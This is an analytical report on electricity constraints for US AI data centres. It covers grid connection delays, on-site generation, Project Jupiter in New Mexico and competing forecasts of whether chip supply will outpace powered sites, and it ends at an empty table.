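Even where a region has enough power plants, the power lines to a particular site may be full. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a survey by engineers at Aalborg University in Denmark, gives 18 to 36 months as the time to build a data centre and 5 to 10 years as the time to expand the grid.

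Before construction of a transmission line can start, the grid operator has to show that the line is needed, and the builder has to choose a route, secure the land, study the economic and environmental effects, and obtain permits from every state the line crosses. Construction also requires cables and large transformers, and lead times for both roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. Ordering equipment early saves little time if the route is still in dispute.

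According to PJM's July auction report, delays to transmission upgrades have already significantly changed how much power the zones covering Virginia and the mid-Atlantic coast could import. This did not affect the auction result because the whole region was short of supply, but it would matter if new plants opened elsewhere in PJM.

Ontiveros and colleagues expect a large expansion of transmission only in the 2030s, when the biggest electricity buyers may be able to guarantee the cost of whole lines. So until 2030, new lines will probably relieve some local bottlenecks but add little to the country's total headroom.

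### How a data centre gets a grid connection

A data centre developer applies to the local utility, which checks whether its lines, substations and power supply can serve the site. The utility then gives a date for supplying the power, which can slip. Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise 500 megawatts for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because transformers or high-voltage circuit breakers are late. Developers often have to post large deposits or promise to pay for the power whether they use it or not, while many utilities pay no penalty for missing their dates.

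Waiting times vary widely between regions, according to Song and colleagues:

| Market | Operating data centres (GW) | Planned (GW) | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 11.3 | 37.5 | 7 |
| Atlanta | 1.8 | 10.0 | 5 |
| Dallas | 1.8 | 10.0 | 2.5 |

The identical figures for Atlanta and Dallas suggest that the capacity columns are rough. Some of the planned data centres will never be built, because a developer who doesn't know which utility can deliver first has good reason to apply in several places and build only where power arrives soonest. Rules that served customers in order of application made this worse by rewarding early applications, even from applicants without land or money.

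Duplicate applications can end up in official forecasts. PJM has no queue for large customers, and PJM (2026) says it relies on utilities to report the large customers they expect, which it uses in its demand forecast. Two utilities could each include the same company's project in good faith. In September, PJM began reviewing submissions from 12 utilities under new guidelines that give more weight to how likely each project is to be built.

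FERC's rule changes have mostly concerned data centres next to power plants. In December 2025, it ordered PJM to write clear rules for them and to create new transmission services. At the Department of Energy's direction, it also opened a rulemaking on faster connections for customers above 20 megawatts. A FERC official said in October 2026 that the agency was still considering reforms.

ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has no capacity auction and relies on electricity prices to attract new plants. Since July 2026, its rules have provided for studying large customers' competing connection requests together in batches. Each site gets a limit on how much power it may draw from the grid, and sites that bring generators or accept interruptions can connect more equipment than the lines alone would allow. ERCOT says this lets a site use more of its planned power sooner but does not speed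 up the connection itself.

Texas also reviews deals in which an existing power plant supplies a data centre next door, since other customers lose capacity they relied on. Amazon's cloud division, for example, plans to take 1,200 megawatts for a data centre beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant. The state can refuse such a deal or require the data centre to cut its power use in an emergency.

Texas paused approvals of data centres in August 2026. The pause appears to have delayed approvals without stopping new applications, since Song and colleagues' September survey still lists ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, as accepting them, unlike the grid operators in Denmark and the Netherlands.

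### Whether planners undercount spare capacity

Some researchers argue that the grid can take far more new demand than planners say. Utilities usually compare a customer's maximum demand with the capacity available at the yearly peak, but the grid has spare plants and lines during most other hours. Song and colleagues cite an analysis that found the country could connect 76 gigawatts of new demand, about 10% of its current peak, if the new customers accepted a curtailment rate of 0.25%.

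The 76 gigawatts are not accredited capacity, because the grid would still be short at the peak if the new customers refused to cut back. Ontiveros and colleagues accept that flexible data centres could make tens of gigawatts available, but they doubt contracts and regulation will change quickly enough for this to matter soon. They also say that utilities often struggle to calculate their spare capacity and that skilled developers can find some that utilities have missed.

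Demand forecasts may be the weaker part of the planners' case. PJM's latest shortfall would disappear if its forecast of peak demand were about 7.3 gigawatts too high, an error of just over 4%. Something close to this seems to have happened. In *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, Howland (2026) reported in November that utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might now need to buy as little as 630 megawatts in its one-time auction, down from the original 6,800.

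The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, is more pessimistic. In its latest long-term assessment, it forecasts that American summer peak demand will rise by 224 gigawatts over ten years, or about 22 gigawatts a year, mostly because of data centres. That increase is almost 70% larger than the one in its previous assessment. Ontiveros and colleagues report that NERC also found risks of a shortage over the next decade in 13 of the 23 areas it studies across North America. If NERC's forecast is right, demand will grow faster than accredited capacity even at the end of the decade.

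However, NERC builds its forecast largely from what utilities and grid operators submit, so the forecast can include the same duplicates. NERC published the assessment in February 2026, months before utilities in PJM lowered their figures.

*PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that advocates for household customers and PJM's market monitor, an independent company that looks for abuses in its markets, asked PJM to go further and postpone the auction planned for December 2026 until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily and threaten reliability.

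A lower forecast is good news for data centres only if the projects missing from it were duplicates or speculative. Some developers may instead have given up waiting for a connection or decided to generate their own power. PJM's shortfall would then shrink because the grid had failed to supply them.

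## On-site power plants and flexible data centres

Speed-to-power is the time a data-centre site needs to obtain usable electricity. A developer facing a long wait for a grid connection can get power sooner by generating it on site or by promising to use less in the few hours a year when the grid is short of power. The industry calls on-site generation behind-the-meter power because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. Both options are expensive or inconvenient, but AI companies accept them because a gigawatt of compute earns far more than its electricity costs.

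### What a year of waiting costs

Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, value a delay by the rent that the chips would have earned. They use a price of $2.40 an hour for an H100 and allow 131 megawatts of peak demand for 100,000 of them. One gigawatt then supports about 763,000 H100s, which would rent for about $16 billion a year. Even expensive electricity costs much less than that:

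| One gigawatt for a year | Price per kWh | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity in Houston | $0.055 | $0.5 billion |
| Solar farm with batteries in West Texas | $0.27 | $2.4 billion |
| Rent from the chips | | $16 billion |

At these prices, solar power with batteries costs $1.9 billion a year more than grid power, and the chips' rent covers that in six weeks. But the extra cost recurs every year, and over 25 years it adds up to about $20 billion at the study's discount rate of 7%. On the same basis, waiting for the grid would cause a one-time loss of about $14 billion of rent if it took one extra year, or $38 billion if it took three. The solar plant therefore pays off only if it opens at least a year and a half before the grid connection would.

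The $16 billion probably overstates what many companies lose. Using Epoch AI's figure that a site needs 2.5 times as much power as its chips, a gigawatt would hold about 570,000 H100s and earn $12 billion. More importantly, the rent has to pay for the chips, so a company that can postpone its chip order until the site has power loses only the profit. If a third of the $16 billion were profit, the solar plant would have to open about five years before the grid connection to pay off.

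A delay may cost AI developers much more than the rent. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's revenue from selling access to its models is tens of billions of dollars a year per gigawatt. A developer without enough compute may also lose customers to a rival. A delay matters least when chips are the binding constraint, because a company with another powered site can install its chips there.

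### A comparison across the United States

Newkirk and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, compared ways of powering 100,000 H100s at 4,317 locations in the continental United States. For each location they estimated hourly demand from the chips, which run at about 86% of their maximum power during training, and from cooling, which depends on the weather. They then searched for the cheapest solar or gas plant that could meet all of that demand in at least 99% of the year's hours. Finally, they added the cost of the delay:

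speed-adjusted cost = (building costs + running costs + rent lost before opening) ÷ electricity delivered

All four quantities are present values. The model gives these waiting times and costs before the adjustment:

| Source of power | Wait | Cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Solar with batteries | 2 years | $0.27 in West Texas, $0.21 at a site in Colorado, $0.61 at a foggy site in northern California |
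| Gas plant of 10 to 20 megawatts | 4 years | $0.25 to $0.30 |
| Large gas plant that also uses its waste heat | 4 years | Falls towards grid prices as the plant gets bigger |
| Grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years | $0.055 in Houston, $0.185 in south-eastern California |

The solar figures are for a design that uses direct current throughout. Panels and batteries produce direct current and chips run on it, but most data centres distribute alternating current. Avoiding the conversions saves 18% on average. Cost varies so much between locations because the batteries must last through the longest cloudy spell. The Colorado and California sites get almost the same sunlight over a year, but the worst five days are much darker in California.

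Before adjusting for lost rent, grid power is usually the cheapest option. After the adjustment, solar with direct current is cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%, including Maine, Georgia and East Texas, where grid connections are relatively quick. Gas is cheapest almost nowhere because places with cheap gas tend to have cheap grid power too. If a gas plant could open in three years instead of four, gas would be cheapest in 35% of locations, mostly in the upper Midwest, Appalachia and the Pacific Northwest, and solar in about 55%.

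In the median location, solar keeps its lead over the grid until GPU rents fall to $1.61 per hour, a third below the price the study uses. The study's assumption about grid waiting times is weaker. Because data on large customers are scarce, it uses the median time between application and opening for power plants that began operating between 2018 and 2023. It assumes a three-year wait in Georgia, while Song and colleagues' survey gives five years for data centres in Atlanta. A longer wait would help solar there.

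Land is a bigger problem for the solar result. The study assumes that solar panels need about 4 acres per megawatt and that developers can buy all the land they need without delay. A one-gigawatt data centre would need 4 gigawatts of panels to match its yearly consumption. These would cover about 17,000 acres, and supplying the data centre through cloudy weather would take more land. Some of the safety equipment for large direct-current systems is also not yet on the market.

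The study leaves out gas engines, fuel cells and other equipment that developers are buying for speed. It also omits rented turbines, which it predicts will run out as construction continues. The results therefore support the importance of speed over electricity price more strongly than they support solar as the best way to get power quickly.

### What developers install, and for how long

Reciprocating engines burn gas to push pistons, as a car engine does, while fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Ontiveros and colleagues say data-centre operators are buying both because they arrive sooner than large turbines. Suppliers such as Bergen Engines, Wärtsilä and Bloom Energy have benefited, and the shortage of turbines from the biggest makers has been easier to work around than many feared. Developers mostly ask for on-site power to start in 2027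 or 2028, while grid connections often slip towards 2030.

These machines come in small units, so a site can start with a few and add more. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, has applied for an air permit for up to 933 megawatts of gas generation at its Goodnight campus in Texas. Ontiveros and colleagues expect about 665 megawatts of that to come from 19 turbines of about 35 megawatts each. Crusoe has also agreed to take 525 megawatts from existing power plants.

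Most on-site plants supply a data centre only until its grid connection is ready. Small turbines and engines suit this purpose because the owner can move them afterwards. A solar farm or a large gas plant is harder to move and needs many years of use to repay its cost. Meta plans never to connect its Ohio campus to PJM's grid, and it has based its El Paso and Louisiana sites on their own large gas plants.

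### The forecast that on-site power will overtake the grid

Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that well over half of the data-centre capacity opening in the United States from 2028 will use on-site power. They expect the market for on-site power equipment to pass 50 gigawatts a year by 2029, more than twice the accredited capacity they expect the grid to add.

SemiAnalysis forecasts the need for on-site power by estimating the demand from new data centres and subtracting what the grid can supply. An error in either estimate changes the forecast by the same amount. If a shortage of chips holds back new data centres, or flexible demand frees more grid capacity, the need for on-site power will be smaller. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest, because it sells the models behind these estimates to investors and promotes its early recommendation of Bloom Energy in the same report.

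The forecast depends on AI companies accepting less reliable power. Data centres have traditionally aimed for "five nines", or running 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. A good grid connection provides three or four nines, and batteries and diesel generators make up the difference. An on-site plant has no grid to back it up, so it would need many spare machines to reach five nines, which Ontiveros and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive.

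AI developers and some cloud companies reportedly now tolerate more interruptions, both when training models and when running them for customers. Meta aims for only 99% uptime at many of its own AI data centres, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year, and these sites have no backup generators.

Accepting slightly lower uptime can make financial sense. Raising a one-gigawatt site from 99% to 99.9% uptime would add about 79 hours of operation a year, worth roughly $145 million in rent. Backup generators would cost about $1 billion, so they would take about seven years to pay for themselves. Newkirk and colleagues similarly find that raising a solar plant's uptime from 90% to 99% is worth the cost in nearly every climate, but raising it to 99.9% is not worth it anywhere based on the value of compute alone.

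Ontiveros and colleagues give an uptime target only for Meta, so it is unclear how widely other companies have lowered theirs. They also say tenants are more lenient because they have nowhere else to go. Tenants could become stricter again if powered sites became plentiful.

### Gas supply, permits and neighbours

On-site plants avoid the wait for a grid connection but have delays of their own. Newkirk and colleagues cite waiting lists of four to seven years for new gas turbines, although a growing second-hand market has made some turbines available sooner. Gas prices matter less than these delays. In their model, an increase of $1 per million British thermal units (Btu) raises the cost of power from a small gas plant by about 1.2 cents per kWh. For a gigawatt, this comes to about $100 million a year, less than 1% of the cost of renting the chips.

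Getting the gas to the site is harder. FERC chair Laura Swett said in October that infrastructure bottlenecks were the only thing restricting access to American gas (Howland, 2026, *FERC proposes easing regulatory pathway for gas pipeline, LNG projects*). FERC was then proposing to make pipelines easier to approve.

Local opposition, mostly over air pollution and water, can also delay a plant. However, on-site generation may reduce the harm data centres do to the local power supply. *Certificates without Electrons* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) compared areas near data centres with similar areas elsewhere before and after companies released large AI models. It estimates that AI activity caused 0.5 to 1 extra power outages a year nearby. Where data centres had their own generation, the harm to local power quality reversed. The method is indirect because companies rarely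 reveal when and where they train a model, and the researchers could verify training details for only four models.

### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter in southern New Mexico shows how these limits can combine. Oracle is developing the 1,400-acre campus for OpenAI, at a cost of up to $165 billion. Up to 2.45 gigawatts of Bloom fuel cells would power it, instead of the two gas plants planned earlier. The site depends on an 18-mile pipeline called Green Chile, which would cost about $60 million. The Texas company Energy Transfer had hoped to open the pipeline in August 2026.

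In March, the State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross 0.63 miles of state land (Source New Mexico, *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline*, 2026). Federal staff then objected that the application to FERC lacked a historic-preservation review. In May, the federal Bureau of Land Management approved 16 miles on federal land after a review of 14 days instead of the usual year (Source New Mexico, *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for NM data center*, 2026).

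The land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused again in July. She considered the burden on the state's water and other resources extreme and saw little benefit for state lands (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline*). Energy Transfer had to find another route and postponed the pipeline's opening to February 2027, according to its federal filings (Source New Mexico, 2026, *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027*). The state had delayed the pipeline but not stopped it, though FERC's review was still drawing objections in October. The state's attorney general called the review inadequate (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*).

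In September, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which lets a company suspend some obligations because of events outside its control. Oracle wanted the right to delay payments if the site missed its 2028 target, according to ABC Money's *Oracle force majeure notice rattles $165bn data centre plan* (2026). The company said the project was still on schedule.

Oracle is also considering trucking in compressed gas. Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Oracle ran a data centre near Salt Lake City this way for more than a year, at about four times the price of pipeline gas. Oracle could afford that, because if pipeline gas cost $3 per million Btu, trucking would add about $540 million a year per gigawatt at the fuel use implied by the pipeline's size, or about 3% of the rent from the chips.

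The main obstacle is the number of trucks needed. Freedom Bunker's *From Force Majeure To Forced Haulage* (2026), which draws on the same Bloomberg report, estimates that one large trailer would fuel 100 megawatts for only about 40 minutes. At that rate, 4% of the campus would need 36 trailers a day, and the whole campus would need about 880. Trucks could get the first buildings running but could not replace the pipeline.

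The air permit may now delay the project longer than the pipeline. Without the permit, Oracle can construct the buildings but not the power plant. The state had scheduled a public hearing for 19 October. *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026) reported projected emissions of 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, twice those of Albuquerque. In October, state staff noted that some estimated pollutant concentrations had doubled, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). The developers then proposed a cap on the fuel cells' output, which they said would cut permitted emissions by about 35%.

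These changes required another review. *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay* (Ashraf) reported that the company building the power plant gave up its right to a decision by 23 November, which avoided a possible refusal. In early November, the state and the developers asked to cancel the hearing, by then set for 7 December. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reported that the finished buildings had no power and that the decision would probably fall to the next state government. Governor-elect Deb Haaland plans to pause large data-centre projects on her first day in office.

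A $60 million pipeline can therefore delay the use of equipment worth far more. If the first 100 megawatts of chips stood idle for six months, the lost rent would be about $800 million. But Oracle can avoid much of that loss by sending the chips to other sites, so the delay may reduce computing capacity in New Mexico more than Oracle's total.

Fuel cells also raise pollution concerns. According to *Строительство дата-центр Oracle на 2,5 ГВт заблокировано регулятором* (2026), a Russian trade-press report on Jupiter, Amazon dropped a plan in 2024 to use Bloom fuel cells at three Oregon data centres. The fuel cells could have produced more emissions than the local grid, which runs mainly on hydropower.

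### Using less power for a few hours a year

Flexible demand needs no new pipeline. Flexible customers could add 76 gigawatts of demand to the American grid, according to an estimate in a 2025 Duke University study. That is about five years of accredited capacity additions at the current pace. For this, they would have to give up 0.25% of the electricity they could use in a year, which is equal to shutting down for 22 hours or running at half power for 44.

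PJM lists three ways a data centre can reduce its draw from the grid: moving computing work to another time or place, running backup generators and discharging batteries. Even if the chips stopped instead, losing 0.25% of a year's rent would cost about $40 million per gigawatt. Waiting a year for a connection costs $16 billion per gigawatt in lost rent.

A company that accepts 99% uptime already tolerates four times as many lost hours as the grid operator would impose. But the operator would choose the hours, which would probably fall close together during heatwaves or cold spells, and an interruption at short notice is worse than planned maintenance.

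Texas has gone furthest in writing rules for flexible data centres. A data centre there can connect at its full size if it lets ERCOT reduce its consumption when transmission lines are overloaded. A 150-megawatt site might have to drop to 100 megawatts, for example. ERCOT relaxes the limit as new lines open, until the site has an ordinary connection. The arrangement requires no on-site generation.

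Another arrangement in Texas combines flexibility with on-site power. A site that needs 1,000 megawatts can agree to take at most 100 from the grid and supply the rest itself. It can start with the 100 megawatts and grow as each generator arrives, and it can sell any surplus to the grid.

In PJM, the argument is about how the grid operator would call on flexible customers. PJM says flexibility could help until new power plants open, provided that it can schedule the reductions through its market, as it schedules power plants, instead of requesting them manually in an emergency. Such reductions become harder as more data centres leave out backup generators, because a data centre without generators or large batteries can reduce its demand only by slowing or stopping its chips.

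## Whether the United States will have more chips than it can power

Musk predicted in Davos that "we'll be producing more chips than we can turn on", perhaps before the end of 2026. He reasoned that AI chip production was growing exponentially while electricity supply was hardly growing. In the World Economic Forum transcript, which garbles some of his numbers, he seems to say that electricity supply was growing about 4% a year.

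Musk said that the United States uses about 500 gigawatts on average, so 4% annual growth would add 20 gigawatts. That is about enough to run the AI chips Patel expects the country to add in 2026, if nobody else needed the new electricity. Growth at that rate could not keep up if chip deliveries doubled every year or if factories and homes took a large share of the new power.

Musk also left open who "we" are, since TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan and buyers install them in many countries. A claim about the United States that can be tested is that the chips bought for American data centres will soon need more power than the sites opening there can supply. Idle chips would follow only if four things were true:

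1. Deliveries of chips grow faster than the grid's supply of dependable power.
2. On-site power plants and flexible demand do not fill the gap.
3. Most of the chips have to run in the United States.
4. Buyers accept chips that they cannot yet run.

If buyers refuse such chips, a shortage of power will show up as smaller orders instead.

Musk had a commercial interest in the subject. In the same conversation, he said that Tesla and SpaceX were each working towards making 100 gigawatts of solar equipment a year in the United States. He also said that orbit would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years. SpaceX would launch the satellites for this.

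### Two forecasts with the same demand

The best-known estimate in support of Musk comes from the investment bank Morgan Stanley. In September 2026 it estimated that American data-centre developers would be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028, or 34% of what they need, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Broadcom shielded as AI power crunch hits chip supply chain*. Morgan Stanley had already counted the alternatives to the grid, which 李's *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”* lists as about 19 gigawatts of on-site gas turbines and engines, about 6 gigawatts of Bloom fuel cells, some nuclear power and converted cryptocurrency mines.

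If the 32-gigawatt shortfall is 34% of the requirement, developers need about 94 gigawatts from 2026 to 2028 and will get about 62. SemiAnalysis thinks the data centres will open, but its forecast implies almost the same demand. Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that the United States will add 21 gigawatts of data centres in 2026 and 84 gigawatts in 2030. Steady growth between those years would be about 41% a year, giving 30 gigawatts in 2027, 42 in 2028, and a total of 93 from 2026 to 2028.

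The match is partly luck, since the middle years are interpolated and the two firms may count different buildings. Still, they seem to disagree much less about how much power data centres want than about how much they can get:

| Gigawatts, 2026 to 2028 | Morgan Stanley | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Needed by new US data centres | about 94 | about 93 |
| On-site gas and fuel cells | about 25 | 40 or more |
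| Grid and other sources | about 37 | up to 53 |
| Not supplied | 32 | 0 |

The 40 gigawatts comes from the title of the SemiAnalysis report, which is phrased as a question, and may not be a total for the same three years. The zero is an assumption, because SemiAnalysis counts any power the grid cannot supply as sales for makers of on-site equipment.

SemiAnalysis's own figures make that assumption look optimistic. The firm expects the grid to add barely 15 gigawatts of accredited capacity a year, or about 45 over three years, for all customers combined. Supplying 53 gigawatts of data centres would therefore require either letting reserves shrink or generating well over 40 gigawatts on site. Morgan Stanley's 37 gigawatts also looks optimistic, because it would leave very little for other customers.

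Labour may limit on-site plants more than equipment does. 李 cites a CSIS estimate that the existing workforce can install only about 10 to 20 gigawatts of new gas plants a year, and that the country needs more than 140,000 additional skilled workers by 2030. Morgan Stanley's 19 gigawatts of on-site gas comes to about 6 gigawatts a year. Gas plants for the grid add just under 10 gigawatts a year in 2026 and 2027, bringing the total to around 16, in the upper half of the range. SemiAnalysis expects 50 gigawatts a year of on-site equipment by 2029, which is possible only if the workforce grows quickly or if engines and fuel cells need far less labour per gigawatt than large gas plants.

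The two firms' forecasts differ most for 2029. Morgan Stanley thinks the cumulative shortfall could reach 68 gigawatts that year, according to The Tribune's *AI race may depend more on access to power, infrastructure*. The shortfall would then grow more in 2029 than in the three years before it.

Any projected power shortfall is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If developers need a fifth less power than Morgan Stanley forecasts, the requirement falls from 94 gigawatts to 75 and the shortfall from 32 to 13. An error of that size is plausible, because Morgan Stanley derives the requirement from its forecast of chip sales, and a data centre may draw 2 rather than 2.5 times the rated power of its chips.

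### Whether chip deliveries will outrun the sites

The supplies of chips and sites look fairly evenly matched for 2027. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to get about 43% more N3 wafers that year if AI's share of N3 rises as they forecast and total output stays the same, which is close to the 41% growth in data centres that SemiAnalysis's forecast implies. The supply of chips is more likely to outgrow the supply of sites in 2028, when the new N3 and memory factories start to produce in volume.

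Nvidia's outlook suggests a faster rise in chip supply. In November 2026 the company raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year ending in January 2028 from 70% to about 75% (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Revenue will grow faster than the gigawatts of chips sold if memory and complete racks keep getting more expensive. For example, if revenue per gigawatt rose 20%, 75% more revenue would mean about 46% more gigawatts.

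SemiAnalysis's forecast is poorly suited to detecting a mismatch between chips and sites. It tracks data centres building by building, but it also uses the firm's own forecast of chip demand to support the total, so its totals for chips and sites will tend to agree. Morgan Stanley compares chip sales with a separate estimate of power, which comes closer to testing Musk's claim. But SemiAnalysis is probably the better judge of which construction sites are real.

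When Nvidia reported its results on 17 November, demand for its chips still exceeded supply, according to Colette Kress, cited in IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned that month. Nvidia was trying to get more wafers, substrates (the boards on which chips sit) and advanced packaging. Kress also called land, power and buildings critical. Her account does not support Musk's suggestion that the surplus might arrive in 2026.

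TSMC said in January that wafers, not power, were the bottleneck. That may be true of the big cloud companies but misleading about other companies. Morgan Stanley believes that new power is going mostly to "a handful of large, credit-worthy players", The Tribune reports, and these are also the customers TSMC hears from most.

### What it means if half of the planned capacity is never built

Goldman Sachs estimates that only 50% of planned data-centre capacity may be built in the near term, according to The Week's *Data centers*. This percentage isn't directly comparable with Morgan Stanley's 34%, which is based on the power needed for the chips that it expects companies to buy. Goldman's is a share of plans, so its significance depends on how many of those plans were serious.

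*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that large customers in the United States are waiting for over a terawatt of grid connections, more than ten times what Morgan Stanley forecasts will be needed over three years. If developers built half of that, the country would still have far more sites than chips. But losing half of the projects that already have land, permits and equipment would cause a severe shortage.

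Much of the Texas queue may be speculative. In April 2026, the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of connection requests, of which SemiAnalysis considers 311 speculative. The remaining 99 gigawatts still exceed the state's record peak demand of about 85, so they are more than the Texas grid could connect soon.

Another version of the claim spread in April 2026, when Bloomberg reported figures from the research firm Sightline Climate. Sightline expected about 12 gigawatts of American data centres in 2026 and found only about 5 under construction. Other outlets turned this into headlines saying that half of the year's data centres would be delayed or cancelled. Knuhtsen and colleagues answer that satellite images show the two largest hyperscalers alone have more than 5 gigawatts under construction. They say most of the projects described as delayed were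 never going to open in 2026. The developer Cloudburst, for example, planned 50 megawatts for that year at a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Texas, but some public estimates counted all 1.2 gigawatts.

This is a good rebuttal of the Sightline figure for 2026, because a building due within months is visible from above. It is much weaker for 2028, because many of the sites in question are still fields. SemiAnalysis also points out that its forecast for the end of 2026 moved by only about 1% in six months for data centres that hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for those they lease, but a stable forecast can still be wrong. The firm sells the model, and its best-known success in the article, a prediction of 1.7 gigawatts for the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2026, matches what CoreWeave had promised and had not yet come true when SemiAnalysis cited it.

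TechInsights expects far less construction than SemiAnalysis. Its *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) forecast in April that the whole world would add a little over 100 gigawatts in five years, compared with more than 200 announced. SemiAnalysis's path totals about 236 gigawatts in the United States alone from 2026 to 2030. If TechInsights is closer to the truth, there will be a large surplus of chips unless chipmakers cut production, because the chips Morgan Stanley expects to be sold would need 94 gigawatts in the United States by 2028.

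### Building abroad and replacing old chips

Companies can send chips to other countries if American sites cannot power them. Morgan Stanley estimates that 14 gigawatts of demand from American hyperscalers could move to Asia by 2030, and according to 李 it has cut its forecast of the American share of the world's computing power from 60% to 55%. That cut would lower a requirement of 94 gigawatts by about 8 gigawatts, or a quarter of the shortfall.

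The bank nevertheless says that it does not see international expansion "as a solution to the US power problem", and the arithmetic supports this. If the United States takes 55% of new capacity and needs 94 gigawatts, other countries would already take about 77. Placing another 32 gigawatts abroad would require those countries to build over 40% more than planned within three years, and China, which accounts for part of the 77, is mostly closed to the best American chips.

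Other countries have their own obstacles. 李 mentions slow permits in Europe and political risk in the Middle East, and The Week reports that Google had to stop work on two data centres in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review. American limits on chip exports to allies, which CNAS opposes, would also reduce the number of chips that could be sent abroad.

New chips can also replace old ones in data centers that already have power. The energy research firm BloombergNEF recommends this to get more compute before new sites open, according to 华尔街见闻's summary of a column by Chris Bryant of Bloomberg. Replacing a gigawatt of H100s with a gigawatt of Blackwell GPUs raises compute by around 45% and needs no new electricity. But the United States had only about 22 gigawatts of AI compute at the end of 2025, so even replacing all of it would not absorb 32 gigawatts of new chips.

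Few owners seem to have done this by early 2026, when they were still renewing H100 contracts. If more do, Musk's prediction could come true but matter little, because the idle chips would be old ones that nobody wants to pay to run.

### Evidence of idle chips

The clearest report of idle chips comes from Microsoft. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview published around the start of November 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in, but he did not say how many. He said Microsoft lacked finished buildings close to power, so an extra gigawatt from the grid would not necessarily have helped.

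Bryant's column gives a much larger figure, nearly $350 billion of assets that AI companies hold but have not yet put into service. But companies include land, unfinished buildings and equipment awaiting installation in such totals, so a company that builds quickly will always have a large one. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion in 2026, according to CNAS. If the $350 billion belongs mainly to these companies, it equals about six months of their spending, which is not surprising when a data centre takes a year or more to finish. The figure would be evidence of a surplus if servers made up a growing share of it, but the total alone does not show whether they do.

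A large stockpile of chips is unlikely because of how companies buy servers. Bryant notes that hyperscalers usually buy servers and network equipment only months before a data centre opens. Their purchases are therefore a rough sign of the sites they expect to have. They bought $60.1 billion of data-centre products from Nvidia in the three months to 25 October 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. They also put Nvidia's new Rubin systems to work in about a month, half the time Blackwell had taken. Nvidia has an incentive to publicise the fastest cases, but such quick deployment would be unlikely if its largest customers had warehouses full of chips.

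A surplus might appear further up the supply chain instead. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April to $390 billion in October, mostly because of long-term memory contracts. It expects to use $203 billion of these commitments in the year to January 2028. If customers cannot open their sites, Nvidia will owe its suppliers for parts it cannot sell.

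Morgan Stanley expects customers to react in this way and warns that they could postpone deliveries or cancel orders. It sees the greatest risk for makers of memory, optical links and power components. It does not expect the shortage to stop Nvidia or Broadcom from meeting their 2027 forecasts. That expectation is hard to reconcile with a power gap of a third, unless most of the gap opens in 2028 or almost all the delayed and canceled orders are for other companies' chips. The second could happen if, as the bank believes, Nvidia's GPUs produce more output per gigawatt than custom chips, because a company short of power would then install GPUs first.

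The same report says that Nvidia has "confirmed our thesis" that the industry is making more chips than it has places to put them. Nvidia's latest quarterly filing lists shortages of land, power, buildings or capital as risks to its results. This is weak evidence, because companies list anything that might go wrong, and the filing includes three causes besides power.

In August, Nvidia announced in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that it would secure land, power and buildings for its own chips. Hudson Labs, which summarises company filings, reports that Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments for 4.25 gigawatts of IT power at a campus in Ohio, where OpenAI will be the tenant. That much computing equipment would need about 6 gigawatts of supply at peak. Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts, and it has promised some cloud companies that it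 will buy capacity they cannot sell.

Nvidia would have little reason to take on 20-year guarantees if it expected only wafers to limit its sales. A guarantee adds no electricity itself, but it lets the developer borrow and reserves the site for Nvidia's chips while Google's TPUs are gaining customers. The developer, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy, has contracts for 8.8 gigawatts, but only a very small part is under construction and no data centre is operating yet.

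### Delays that more electricity would not fix

Morgan Stanley separates late construction from its power gap. In November it estimated that about 5 gigawatts of American capacity planned for 2028 would open in 2029 instead, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). That is about an eighth of the 42 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis's path implies for 2028. A chip without a finished building is as useless as one without power, but the remedy is different, and individual projects show a wide range of causes:

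| Site | What held it up | Result | Would more electricity have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
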